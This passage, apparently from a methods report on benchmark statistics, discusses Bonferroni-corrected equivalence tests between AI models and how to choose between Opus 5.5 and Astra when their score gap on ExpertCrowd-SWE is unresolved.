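The evidence that Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are equivalent is weaker. The p-value of 0.0035 is below the Bonferroni threshold for the six pairs among Hilbig's four leading models (0.0083), but above the threshold for all 36 pairs among the nine models (0.0014). On a leaderboard of all nine, the pair would therefore be unresolved under Bonferroni's correction, even if the researcher had set the equivalence margin in advance.

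For the leading pair on ExpertCrowd-SWE, the report could read: "Opus 5.5 scored 3.6 points higher than Astra (95% interval −1.4 to 9.7, minimum detectable difference 7.9). This difference is unresolved."

### Choosing a model when the gap is unresolved

If a user has to pick one of two models that cost the same and has no other reason to prefer either, the higher scorer is the better choice, however large the p-value. The 5% threshold is meant to limit how often researchers announce differences that don't exist, which is a different problem from choosing a model.

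If every gap was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that Opus is truly better than Astra on tasks like these is about 90%. Choosing Opus would give an average score about 0.1 points lower than always picking the better model, and choosing Astra would give one about 3.7 points lower. With the more sceptical prior, which gives more weight to small gaps between leading models, the probability is still about 82%.

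The argument is weaker when the choice has other consequences. A company that already uses Astra would have to pay to switch, and the likely gain may not cover the cost. Astra also needs about a fifth as many steps, so a user who cares about speed could reasonably choose it despite its lower score.

The best choice also depends on how many attempts the user can make. Opus's lead grows to 9.5 points (80.9% against 71.4%) when only the best of five runs counts, so it suits anyone who can check several attempts and keep the best. Vrdoljak and colleagues suggest that a user who needs a single attempt to be right would value Astra's consistency. Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, and Opus for nine. But 26.6% of Opus's runs earned full credit, compared with 23.4% of Astra's, so a single attempt on a random task was slightly more likely to be fully correct with Opus. Astra's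 consistency is more useful to someone who repeats the same kinds of task and can learn which ones it handles reliably.
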